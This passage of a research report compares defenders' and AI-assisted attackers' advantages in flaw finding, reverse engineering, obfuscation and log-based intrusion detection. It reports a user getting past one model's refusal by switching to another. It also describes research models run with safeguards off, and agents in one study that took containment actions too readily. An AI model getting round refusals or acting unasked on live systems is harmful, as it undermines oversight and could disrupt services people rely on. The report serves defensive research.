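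Escape also ran Claude Opus 4.8 on Fider without the surrounding product, and the model produced seven findings whether or not it had the source code. Cascade produced more than three times as many in either setting. On this application, the tools around the model mattered far more than access to the source code.

Aikido also paid the security consultancy Doyensec to compare its product with XBOW's on the same two applications. *Aikido vs XBOW*, Frelas's account of the results, reports that Aikido's product, which reads the code first, found 49 flaws and XBOW's found 31. Only seven findings matched. On Fider, XBOW's product found more flaws without the code, 24 to 17. The products also differ in other ways, such as whether they can log in as several users at once, so the difference in totals doesn't measure the value of source code.

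### Sorting real flaws from false alarms

Finding more candidate flaws helps a defender only if someone can tell which ones are dangerous. For Tenable, eleven experts spent more than 500 hours in one month testing Claude Mythos Preview, using 40 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. Tenable doesn't report how many flaws were found with and without the code. The experts checked whether an attacker could reach the flawed code and whether some other protection already blocked the attack, and found that only a fraction of the findings were a real danger. Repeating the same prompt on the same code changed the number and severity of findings by as much as 30%. Escape's rise from 26 to 28 findings on Fider would fall within variation of that size.

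One Tenable analyst's use of the model cost $41,700 in the month, a rate of about $500,000 a year. Tenable sells conventional security products and recommends keeping them as the core of a security program, so it has some reason to emphasize the cost and the noise. Still, having to check findings reduces the defender's advantage, because an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works.

In GitHub's work across more than 40 code collections, the model suggested 1,003 possible flaws and kept 139 after checking them against the code. Removing duplicates left 91. GitHub's researchers couldn't reproduce 20 of these, dismissed 52 as minor and reported 19.

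How noisy the findings are depends heavily on what the model can inspect and test. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, showed models one function at a time and asked whether it was vulnerable. General-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless functions. The researchers work for a company that sells a rival model, and a single function is often not enough to judge, since a check that seems to be missing may be elsewhere in the code. By contrast, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the published evidence on AI and software flaws, report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Mythos Preview. Tenable may have found the same model's results noisier partly because it applied a stricter test, since a flaw can be real even if no attacker could reach it.

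Defenders can also check each finding on a private copy of the whole system, whereas an outsider may have only the live site.

### Rules that only the owner knows

In 34.6% of the 1,353 failed attempts on AnonVul, the agent never identified the rule the program was breaking, which was the most common reason for failure. In Gitea, a collaborator with read-only rights could fetch a software release that the owner hadn't yet published. GPT-5.4, working from outside, reported four real defects in the program but never identified that the release was unpublished and that this user shouldn't be able to see it.

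In *The Symmetry Problem* (2026), Steven van der Baan of the security company NCC Group argues that attackers' and defenders' AI tools are both weak at finding flaws such as a wrong discount or a broken billing rule, so neither side has an advantage with them. In this account, both sides' tools learned from the same published flaws, which seldom include such mistakes because they make sense only within one company's business.

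A company that owns software can tell its model how the software is supposed to behave. The company has specifications, contracts, descriptions of each job role and staff who remember why a feature works as it does. Like source code, this knowledge is privileged data, and a thief who stole the code wouldn't necessarily get it.

Source code sometimes reveals the rule anyway. In Outline, the stricter check on adding one person was good evidence that the looser check on adding a group was a mistake. GitHub's model confirmed 38 of its 241 suspected access-control flaws and 6 of its 24 suspected business-logic flaws. The business-logic rate was the highest for any named category, so models can often infer the rules from the code. But if the code consistently applies the wrong rule, they can't infer the right one. If the payroll program let managers go on reading their old team's payslips after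 moving to another department, the code wouldn't show whether the company wanted this so that managers could answer questions about past pay, or whether nobody had thought about it.

AnonVul offers some indirect evidence of how much this knowledge helps. When agents knew the names of the programs, only 4.9% of their failures came from not inferring the rule, compared with 34.6% in the main experiment. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but knowing what a product is for seems to help a model work out its rules. Neither AnonVul nor the companies' tests compared agents with and without the owner's written rules, which would be a direct test.

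Knowing the rules that software should enforce helps its owner most with flaws whose harm isn't obvious, such as a refund that the system should have denied. Attackers can exploit some other flaws without knowing the rules, such as one that lets them open a colleague's payslip.

### How large the advantage is

Source code made AI agents about 1.6 times as likely to succeed on real business-logic flaws within a small, fixed budget. It doubled their success rate on tiny programs with planted flaws. Aikido's sevenfold figure for serious flaws is better treated as an upper limit, and Escape's comparison suggests that source code gives almost no advantage on serious flaws in some applications. These are success rates within a fixed budget, so they don't convert directly into Anderson's λ, which compares search times.

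Source code gives defenders the largest advantage in finding flaws that leave few outward signs, such as a built-in password or a memory error in a program that outsiders can reach only over a network. The advantage is smallest for installation mistakes and flaws visible in the program's replies.

AnonVul also makes it possible to compare the benefit of source code with that of a stronger model. Without the code, GLM 5.2 finds 18 flaws and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 finds 26. With the code, GLM 5.2 finds 28, so a defender using it would be practically level with an attacker using Opus 4.8 without the code. A defender with the code would be clearly ahead using GPT-5.4, which finds 33, but far behind using Kimi K2.6, which finds only 9. On these figures, source code can make up for a model that is somewhat weaker than the attacker's, but not for one that is much weaker.

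## When attackers can work without the private source code

Private source code gives a company an advantage only if attackers can't read it or work out its logic. Most commercial programs contain some code that anyone can lawfully download and read. Someone who buys a copy of a program can also use a model to recover much of its logic from the binary.

### Public code inside private products

Programmers rarely write a whole product themselves. The payroll company's engineers probably wrote the code that calculates pay, but they may have taken the code that draws payslips from an open-source project. Black Duck, a software auditor, examined 947 commercial codebases between November 2024 and October 2025. According to its *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026), 98% of them contained open-source code, and the average application had 1,180 open-source components, 30% more than a year earlier.

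The 98% is a share of codebases, not of lines of code, so a program with one small public component counts the same as one that is almost entirely public. Companies usually commission these audits for a merger, a regulatory check or an internal review, so the sample may not represent all software. Even so, products with no public code seem to be rare.

An attacker can search a public component for flaws as easily as the company that uses it, and sometimes doesn't need to because the flaws are already known. In Black Duck's data, 87% of codebases contained at least one known vulnerability, and only 7% of components were the latest version. However, Black Duck sells tools for finding such problems, and many of the listed vulnerabilities may not be exploitable in a particular product. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* reports that AI found a dozen previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, a public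 library that, by industry estimates, encrypts at least two-thirds of internet traffic.

A company knows which components it uses, and that list is privileged data. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep such a list but will not require them to publish it. The list may miss code that developers copied in by hand. Black Duck's auditors needed deeper analysis, such as matching fragments of code, to identify 16% of the components. They can also identify some components from compiled code alone, as could an attacker with the binary.

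In 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber gave four AI agents the public source code of WordPress, which has about half a billion installations, and asked them to find a way to take over a typical website without an account. TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* describes the flaw they found, which was in the core program and affected a standard installation with no add-ons. People had been examining this code for more than twenty years. WordPress released fixes and turned on forced automatic updates.

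TrustedSec, a security consultancy, notes that somebody else could give the same model the same code and find nothing. It also argues that a flaw is much less useful to attackers if they can't reach it, for instance because it is behind a login or on an internal network. A company that runs only public code therefore still has one useful kind of privileged access, because it controls which parts of its system outsiders can reach.

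Searching public code is cheap enough to repeat many times. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash the machine, along with several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found a flaw that earlier testing had missed for 16 years. Anyone with the model and the money could have run the same searches, so defenders had a head start in finding these flaws only because access to the model was restricted.

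### Recovering flaws from binaries

Reverse engineers study a binary with a disassembler, which lists its machine instructions, and a decompiler, which turns them into approximate source code. AI agents can now run these tools themselves.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents find and exploit flaws without source code. Its 100 tasks come from real flaws in 53 open-source projects. For each task, the agent received a vulnerable binary and its patched version, both without symbol names or debugging information. It had no description of the flaw and no web search. An agent recovered the flaw if it produced an input that triggered the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one. To count as an exploit, its attack had to obtain a secret from a server running the vulnerable version.

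| Agent and model | Flaws recovered, of 100 | Flaws exploited, of 100 | Average cost per task | Average hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28.11 | 2.1 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $14.90 | 1.3 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38.34 | 5.8 |

The researchers used the first two models through trusted-access programs with the safeguards off, so ordinary users would probably get refusals. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which recovered almost two-thirds of the flaws but exploited none of them. In a follow-up on 50 tasks, where it also had a written description of each flaw, it produced one exploit.

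Attackers gain less from these results than the recovery rates suggest, because they also need a working exploit, while defenders can benefit from recovery alone. For example, a hospital that buys payroll software could use such an agent to look for flaws in the binary and press the vendor for a fix.

On 20 tasks, Codex recovered 11 flaws when it had only the vulnerable binary and 18 when it also had the patched version. Its exploits rose from two to five, and the average cost fell from $36.59 to $31.42. Comparing the two versions showed the agent where to look and let it check its answer. Wijayadi and colleagues also read all 26 successful exploits from the main test and found that patch differences had pointed directly to the exploited flaw in 17.

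The gain in exploits is less certain than the gain in recoveries because results vary from run to run. In a test on 20 tasks, Codex exploited an average of 11.7% in a single attempt and 25% when given three attempts, so an increase from two exploits to five could be partly luck.

CyberBinGym doesn't measure how much source code helps, because no agent had the source for comparison. The patch also gave agents a strong clue that someone looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have. The tasks cover only memory errors, which an agent can confirm by making the program fail, and not business-logic flaws like those in AnonVul.

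Still, an attacker who can buy a copy of a program has an advantage over one who can only connect to it. In David and Gervais's experiments, agents that could reach small C programs only over a network proved 5% of the planted flaws. CyberBinGym used different programs and models, so a ratio of the two results wouldn't be meaningful, but memory errors that are very hard to find over a network can often be found from a binary.

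Large size doesn't seem to protect a binary much. Codex exploited 15% of the tasks the researchers rated least complex and 27.5% of those they rated most complex, perhaps because a bigger program offers more to work with. Standard protections that the vendor can turn on when compiling helped more. When the researchers rebuilt the 20 programs Codex had exploited with these protections, it exploited only two, although it still identified 15 of the flaws. Part of the drop came from ordinary variation and from failures to deliver the attack.

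### AI against human reverse engineers

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with human reverse engineers on two small programs. In an earlier study, 48 people had analyzed the same programs and written up what they found. The researchers scored each write-up on seven points of understanding. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human analysts on both programs. The other six models did so on at most one program.

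The strong agents jumped around the binary, collecting large amounts of code and rarely rereading any of it, whereas people followed the program's structure step by step and kept returning to functions they had already read.

The team also repeated the test with the original source code in place of what the tools recover from the binary. Richer versions of the code helped the open-weight models substantially but made no significant difference for the leading commercial models. This test measures the value of source code more directly than CyberBinGym does, and for the strongest models that value was close to zero on these programs. However, the programs were small, each model had five attempts per program, and models that already understood nearly everything had little room to improve. The test also measured how well models understood a program, not how well they found unknown flaws.

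The agents' approach may fail on larger programs. Among 4,000 real binaries, the share whose decompiled code was too long for a model's million-token context window ranged from 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the group of programs. The source code of a very large program might not fit either, but its file names and comments would help the owner's model choose what to read.

In Anthropic's report on its model Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues write that the model can reverse-engineer closed-source software. They tried this offline and within the rules of the vendors' bug bounty programs, which invite outsiders to look for flaws. According to the security vendor Penligent, the model rebuilds plausible source code from a binary and then analyzes that code alongside the binary. Penligent warns that this doesn't prove the model can reliably find flaws in binaries at scale. The warning seems fair,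 because Anthropic withheld the details of the more than 99% of its discovered flaws that were still unpatched when it published. But if the method works as described, an attacker who has bought a program can make a rough substitute for its source code.

### Patches and rumors as clues

Patches also give clues to attackers who read public code, as Lee showed with the Firefox fixes. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that attackers may need much less. Madhavapeddy had posted a fix for a web library, which the security newsletter tl;dr sec identifies as cohttp, so that other developers could discuss it. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tested for the flaw (Willison 2026). Such requests used to take a few days to arrive, so a project could reasonably wait a week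 or two before releasing a fix.

Madhavapeddy then gave AI agents only a rough idea of what the flaw was about, and they found it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that this would have made it possible to exploit the flaw well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. One developer's safeguards did little here because another capable model was available.

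This is a single incident, and the person who tested the agents already knew the answer and could tell when they were right. Automated scanners also constantly send suspicious requests to public websites, so the ten-minute interval doesn't prove that someone had used AI to read the fix. In CyberBinGym, written descriptions of the flaws made little difference. On 50 tasks, Codex recovered 90% of the flaws without a description and 86% with one. But those agents already had the patched binary, and a rumor probably helps most when an attacker has no other clue.

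A rumor of a flaw is also more useful when the code is public, because the model can search the code for anything that fits. If the payroll company runs its product only on its own servers, an attacker who hears that something is wrong with payslips still has to test from outside. Public fixes can still expose flaws in private products, however. In June 2026 the security team Calif reported a way to crash several widely used web servers. The team had used the public fixes for two open-source servers to find that others were vulnerable, including Microsoft's closed-source IIS, according to *OpenAI's Codex chained decade-old DoS attacks to crash web servers*. Products that implement the same standard can share a mistake even if they share no code.

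Attackers can begin exploiting a flaw within hours of its official disclosure, long before many organizations install the patch. In April 2026 the security company Sysdig saw the first attack on LMDeploy, a tool for running AI models, 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published a warning about a flaw in it.

### Cal.com closes its source

In April 2026, after five years as an open-source company, the meeting-scheduling software maker Cal.com stopped publishing the code of its main product. Its co-founder, Pumfleet, gave security as the only reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*. Pumfleet argued that AI can now scan a public codebase systematically, so publishing it is increasingly "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Different AI scanners also reported different flaws, which left the company unsure whether its software was safe. Cal.com released a separate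 open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists.

A co-founder of Discourse, an open-source program for online forums, replied that closing the code hides less than people think, because models can work on binaries and running services, and a web application sends much of its code to every user's browser anyway (Discourse, 2026). In this view, closing the code has mainly reduced the number of defenders who can examine Cal.com's whole program.

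AnonVul partly supports both sides. Agents without the source code still found flaws, as Discourse predicts, but they succeeded in 11% of attempts, compared with 18% for agents that had it. At those rates, hiding the code would stop nearly 40% of successful attempts, at least by attackers with small budgets. Attackers who keep trying would presumably make up some of the difference.

Discourse's own scanning is a weaker argument for openness than it appears, because a closed-source company could run the same scans on its private code. One monthly release of Discourse fixed 50 security issues that its team had found with GPT-5.4. For each suspected flaw, an agent had to write a test that demonstrated the problem on a working copy before a person looked at it. A full scan cost about $2,000 at list prices, or around $50 on a subscription, whereas the company had spent tens of thousands of dollars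 on outside security scans the year before.

Openness matters more when many organizations depend on the same code, because they can share the cost of auditing it. If a thorough search of a library costs $20,000 and 1,000 companies split the bill, each pays $20, and they can all use the same fix. A company that wrote its own private version would pay the full amount. But a flaw in the shared library also gives an attacker 1,000 possible victims after a single search. Cost-sharing also needs somebody to organize it. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others for the security of open-source software. The cost-sharing argument for openness is weaker for a product like Cal.com's, which one company develops and mostly sells to its own customers.

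Security reports from outsiders also take time to handle. The maintainer of rclone, a file-transfer project, said in a comment that Willison quotes that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention, so the maintainer couldn't ignore them. Discourse has stopped paying cash rewards for reported flaws because it can no longer judge the claims fairly now that AI has made flaws so easy to find.

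Some critics doubt that security was the real motive. Discourse suggests that competition and investor pressure are more common reasons for closing a codebase, though Discourse sells an open-source product and benefits from the comparison. It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* notes that the code Cal.com ran for its customers had already diverged from the public version, with major rewrites of its login and data handling. Cal.diy also lacks the features that businesses pay for, such as team accounts.

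Pumfleet gave a further reason in a May discussion with the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale (transcript in apenwarr 2026, *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*). Cal.com had no access to Mythos, so it couldn't check its own code with a model that might be able to break it. By that account, the company was using secrecy to make up for its lack of model access. The Tailscale executive was more optimistic, arguing that most software has never had a security review and that AI can now review every change, so software should become harder to attack if companies make the effort. The executive advised small teams that can't afford this to keep their programs off the public internet.

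### Obfuscation

A company that has to ship readable code can obfuscate it, which means rewriting it to behave the same but be harder to understand. Obfuscation matters most for JavaScript, the language of web pages, because browsers receive it as source code.

An early study, *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 obfuscation techniques in four programming languages on 15 models and two coding agents. Obfuscation often made the models worse at finding flaws but sometimes made them better, apparently by removing names and comments that had misled them.

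*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a stronger method called AntiAgent. It starts with programs whose flaws are known, tries many rewrites and keeps those that make an AI agent miss the flaw. It then turns these rewrites into fixed rules, and a model chooses where to apply them in a new program. One rule adds a step that appears to make the user's input safe, but the program still uses the original input.

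The tests of AntiAgent used 40 real JavaScript applications averaging about 37,000 lines of code. Each had one known flaw, which was disclosed only after all the tested models had been released.

| Agent and model | Flaws found in the original code | After an ordinary obfuscator | After AntiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 52.5% | 45% |
| OpenAnt, GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.5% | 47.5% | 35% |
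| ZCode, GLM-5.3 | 70% | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.5% | 50% | 30% |

AntiAgent cut the number of discovered flaws by 52.0% to 60.7%, and the ordinary obfuscator cut it by 20% to 47.5%. The programs AntiAgent rewrote passed all 10,062 of their own tests, but ran 11% slower and took up 37% more space. The ordinary obfuscator broke some programs, and only 88% of the tests passed across all the programs it rewrote.

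The protection weakens when attackers know about it. When the team told Codex that a program might be defended this way, the share of flaws it found rose from 30% to 37.5%. The share reached 42.5% when Codex was also given a description of the rules and comments and unused code were removed, still well below the 62.5% it found in the original code.

Obfuscation leaves the flaw in place, so the owner still has to find and repair it. But the owner keeps the readable version, which restores some of the advantage of private source code. On these 40 programs, a defender using the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the original code would find 70% of the flaws, while an attacker using Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger, leading commercial model, on the obfuscated code would find 45%. However, the attacker in this comparison didn't know about the defense.

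Tian and colleagues assume that attackers have no copy of the original code, but attackers could get one from a thief or an old public release. Cal.com can't rely on that assumption for code that it published before April 2026 and hasn't rewritten since.

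## Detecting intrusions with logs and network telemetry

Intrusion detection uses records such as who logged in to a hospital's network last night. The hospital's own machines produce these records, and an outsider can read them only after breaking in. An attacker looking for software flaws, by contrast, can buy a copy of a payroll program and study it in private for months. Attackers should therefore find it harder to do without the defender's privileged data here than when they search for software flaws. The records help the hospital only if a person or model can tell an intruder's actions from everyone else's.

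### From a recorded event to an investigation

Operating systems can record every file a program opens, every program it starts and every network connection it makes. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built the AuditBench benchmark from such logs in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. One of its three-minute recordings has 1.78 million lines. A standard tool condensed them to 3,189 lines, each giving a program, an action and the thing it acted on.

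Firewalls, login servers and email systems each keep their own records. Larger organizations usually copy these records into one searchable store, such as the one sold by Splunk. The team that watches for attacks, called a security operations center, works from that store.

Monitoring software raises an alert when an event matches a rule or differs too much from normal activity. One rule might look for a file name from an earlier attack, and another for any account that requests more than 1,000 payslips in ten minutes. An analyst then triages the alert, which means deciding whether it points to a real attack.

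An analyst investigating an alert links it to other events. Suppose the alert names a payroll clerk's account. The login records show that the account connected from an unfamiliar internet address, and the firewall records show a second computer communicating with that address. On that computer, the analyst finds a new scheduled task that contacts the same address every hour. The intruder has moved from one machine to another (lateral movement) and left a way back in (persistence). The analyst still has to find out what data the intruder took (exfiltration).

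AI can help at each step. Organizations throw away potentially useful records because people couldn't read them all, and Lohn expects AI to examine more of them. Models can also write detection rules, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that drafts them for cloud services from published threat reports, with 92% precision (the share of its output that was correct) and 98% recall (the share of the correct items it caught). In triage, a model can read the log lines around an alert and explain why they look hostile or harmless. During an investigation, it can write the searches, read the results and choose the next search.

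### What owners can do on their own network

Two of Lohn's arguments for a defensive advantage apply directly to detection. First, defenders can observe their own networks, including the traffic going in and out, the programs running on each computer and the behavior of each user. There is too much activity to watch all of it, but they can look at almost any part. Second, defenders don't have to hide their scans or other activity, whereas an intruder who ran the same scans might set off an alarm.

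Large organizations have staff who watch these records around the clock, and small ones can't afford that. Lohn therefore expects small organizations to benefit a great deal from AI that can investigate alerts reliably without supervision. But there may be limits that no model can overcome. According to signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking a signal out of noise, activity below certain thresholds is undetectable. An intruder patient enough to look like an ordinary employee may stay below them.

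Lohn's second argument is that defenders can use as much computing power as they can afford on their own machines, while an intruder who uses a lot of it there, or who sends data to a model elsewhere, risks detection. Intruders may therefore have to use small models or send very little data to large ones. A defender who notices them can cut the connection or, if necessary, unplug the machine.

Lohn limits this argument to the parts of an attack that take place on systems the defender controls. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws can use any amount of computing power without touching the victim's network. Hiding a backdoor in a running program is also quite a different task from finding one, and a small model may be good enough to hide it. Lohn concludes that researchers will probably have to compare attackers and defenders task by task.

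### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are hard to find even with complete records, because they make up a tiny share of recorded events. Stefan Axelsson described this as the base-rate problem in 1999. Suppose a network records 1,000,000 events a day, and 20 of them belong to an attack. A detector that catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 20 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 2% of its alerts would be real.

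In general, if p is the share of events that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

With p at 0.00002, f has by far the most influence.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
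| 99% | 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.002% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Detecting every intrusion barely changes the result. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.002%, or one false alarm for every 50,000 harmless events.

The last row is less bad for the defender than it looks, because an intrusion usually produces several events and the defender needs to notice only one. If an intruder causes ten hostile events and the detector has a 50% chance of catching each, it will miss all ten about 1 time in 1,000. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a technique that evades the detector once may well evade it every time.

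AI triage adds a second filter. The model has to judge only the 1,020 alerts, 2% of which are real, instead of the million events. If it passes on all the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, analysts receive about 20 of each. The combined false alarm rate is then 0.1% × 2% = 0.002%, as required.

AuditBench gives some idea of whether models can do this. Its triage task includes recordings of real attack techniques and of ordinary work, including some ordinary work that an existing detector had wrongly flagged. Anand and colleagues split each recording into chunks of a few hundred lines and asked five models from 2025 whether each chunk showed an attack. On one of the two data sets, a large public collection of logs from the US defense research agency DARPA, every model recognized all five attacks. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each wrongly flagged 8.3% of the harmless chunks, Llama 4 Maverick 16.6%,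 and the two Gemini 2.5 models about 80%.

At GPT-5's rate, the example would have 83 false alerts a day alongside the 20 real ones, so about one alert in five would be real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the daily work would fall from 170 hours to 17. At the Gemini models' rate, 800 false alerts would remain. These figures are rough because a chunk of log lines isn't the same as an alert and five attacks is a very small sample. The ranking also changed on logs that the researchers recorded themselves, where Llama 4 Maverick made no mistakes and GPT-5 mini missed three of the five attacks.

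The calculation also assumes that the model and the detector make unrelated mistakes. Anand and colleagues found that models tended to raise false alarms over oddly named files and large bursts of activity. Anomaly detectors also flag unusual activity, so triage may remove fewer of their false alarms than calculated.

A defender could also have a model read every event instead of using a detector. On the DARPA logs, GPT-5 searched 64,234 lines for signs of persistence, found three of the four real cases and reported three false ones. That is about 47 false reports per million lines, not far from the target of 20. Its rate for lateral movement was similar, but largely because it reported little, and it found only 1 of 19 cases. It found both cases of data theft with no false reports. At AuditBench's chunk size, reading a million condensed lines a day, once each, would take at least 250 million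 tokens. A large company could pay for that. An intruder would find it very hard to send the same volume of logs to an outside model unnoticed if somebody was watching the traffic.

### How well AI investigates

Researchers have built fewer benchmarks for defense than for attack, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026). The existing defense benchmarks suggest that models follow a lead well but do much worse when they have to find one.

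*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can connect evidence across security logs. It uses 57 tables of logs from a controlled Microsoft cloud environment and a map of how the pieces of evidence in them are connected. In each of the 7,542 questions generated from this map, the model receives one piece of evidence and must find another by searching the tables. The best model earned a reward of 0.606, so these investigations were difficult for the models of 2025 even with a starting point.

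The second skill is threat hunting, the search for intruders when no alert has pointed to one. A later version of *A Survey on Agentic Security* summarizes a 2026 benchmark in which agents had to work out from raw Windows logs, without hints, when the malicious events took place, and leading models did very badly.

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness on machines that an attacker had already taken over. They broke into ten cloud computers running five operating systems, using real flaws and real network traffic, and modeled the attacks on patterns in 372 actual break-ins. Each agent received a copy of a computer's disk and a security product's alerts and scan results, and had to report how the intruder got in, what they left behind and how to repair the damage. Three AI judges scored the reports against 280 points that security experts had written.

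Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score of the 23 models, 72.4%, but no model handled any of the ten machines completely. Agents dealt well with problems that an alert had already flagged but often missed those that could only be found by searching the disk. On average they scored 75.4% for detecting the intrusion and 58.8% for detecting the ways the intruder could get back in, any of which, if missed, could let the intruder return after the cleanup. Their repair plans scored lower than their detection, by 34.7 points for GPT-5.5.

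Some models also act too soon. *OpenSec* (2026) measures how AI agents respond to an incident when an attacker has tampered with the evidence. According to a newsletter's account of the results, techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, GPT-5.2 took steps to contain the attack in every test, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 62.5% of tests, with a false-positive rate of 45%. All four models in the study identified the real threat whenever they acted, so the problem was that they acted too readily. An analyst might lose ten minutes to a false alarm, but an agent could respond to the same alarm by shutting down a hospital's appointment system.

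### More computation and more data

If defenders' computing power gives them an advantage, spending more on an investigation should improve the results. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared the effect of spending on attack and defense. The attack tasks were 39 hacking-competition puzzles, known as Cybench, in which an agent has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

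The defense tasks came from Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a Splunk contest that uses realistic logs from a fictional company. In the scenario, an intruder defaced the company's website and ransomware encrypted its files. Agents answered 31 questions about these incidents, worth 10,300 points, by searching the logs and looking up outside information such as who owned an internet address. For 23 of the questions, they also received the answers to earlier ones, which the contest's players would have had.

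To measure the effect of spending, Kassianik and colleagues replayed each finished run and counted a task as failed if it had cost more than $0.80. They compared the resulting score with that of the full run, which allowed most models up to $2.10 per task.

| Model | Attack score at $0.80 | Attack score, full run | Investigation score at $0.80 | Investigation score, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
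| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that spending more doesn't improve investigation the way it improves attack. The results for the first two models support this, but GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern. DeepSeek v4 Pro's results are weak evidence about attack because its spending limit there was only $0.75. Claude Opus 4.8 on defense and GPT-5.5 on attack also had little room to improve because their scores were near 100%.

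In the most direct test, DeepSeek v4 Flash ran on the contest again with double the budget, $4.20 per question. It made about 500 more tool calls and its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within the range of chance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored far higher with 603 calls than DeepSeek did with more than 4,400. Kassianik and colleagues explain that the extra money often paid for more searches after an agent had already overlooked the important record. An attacker's agent can keep trying until it gets the hidden text, which confirms that it has succeeded, while an investigator with a wrong but plausible story gets no such signal.

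Lohn's second argument is therefore weaker than it sounds, at least for investigations like these. Defenders gain from a model that searches logs well, but running a poor one for more hours may add almost nothing. However, the contest had only 31 questions, all from 2017, and computing power may matter more for the initial reading of millions of events.

The same study gives a rough measure of how much the logs help. Kassianik and colleagues reran six models on the contest without tools, giving them only the question and, where available, the earlier answers.

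| Model | Score with logs and tools | Score without them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 14.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 18.9 |

The high scores without logs almost certainly come from memory, since the contest and its answers have been public for years. GPT-5.5 got more than half the points from the questions alone. No model could have memorized a hospital's logs from last night, so the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are a better guide to real investigations. Removing the tools also removed web search, but most of the drop in scores must come from the missing logs, because the questions are about events on one particular network.

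GLM 4.7 Flash, the weakest model that Kassianik and colleagues tested on the contest, scored 38.4% with the logs, almost twice Fable 5's score without them. No realistic difference between models would make up for missing logs on this task. Source code gave a much smaller advantage, since AnonVul's agents without it still succeeded about 60% as often as those with it. But an intruder seldom needs to answer an investigator's questions, and the contest doesn't measure how well an AI agent could avoid notice, which is the intruder's aim.

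The safety filters on public models interfered much less with investigation than with attack. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 attempts at the hacking puzzles but in only 5 of 93 attempts at the contest questions.

### Network tests without defenders

The best-known measurements of AI attackers leave out detection. In every completed run, two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours or less in half of its 12 runs and 5 hours and 18 minutes in its fastest, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

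Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that its test network had strong security settings but no security team watching it. AISI gave the same caveat about its earlier simulated networks, which had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert. The tests show that a model can find a route through a well-configured network, but they don't measure whether a defender reading the logs would have stopped it.

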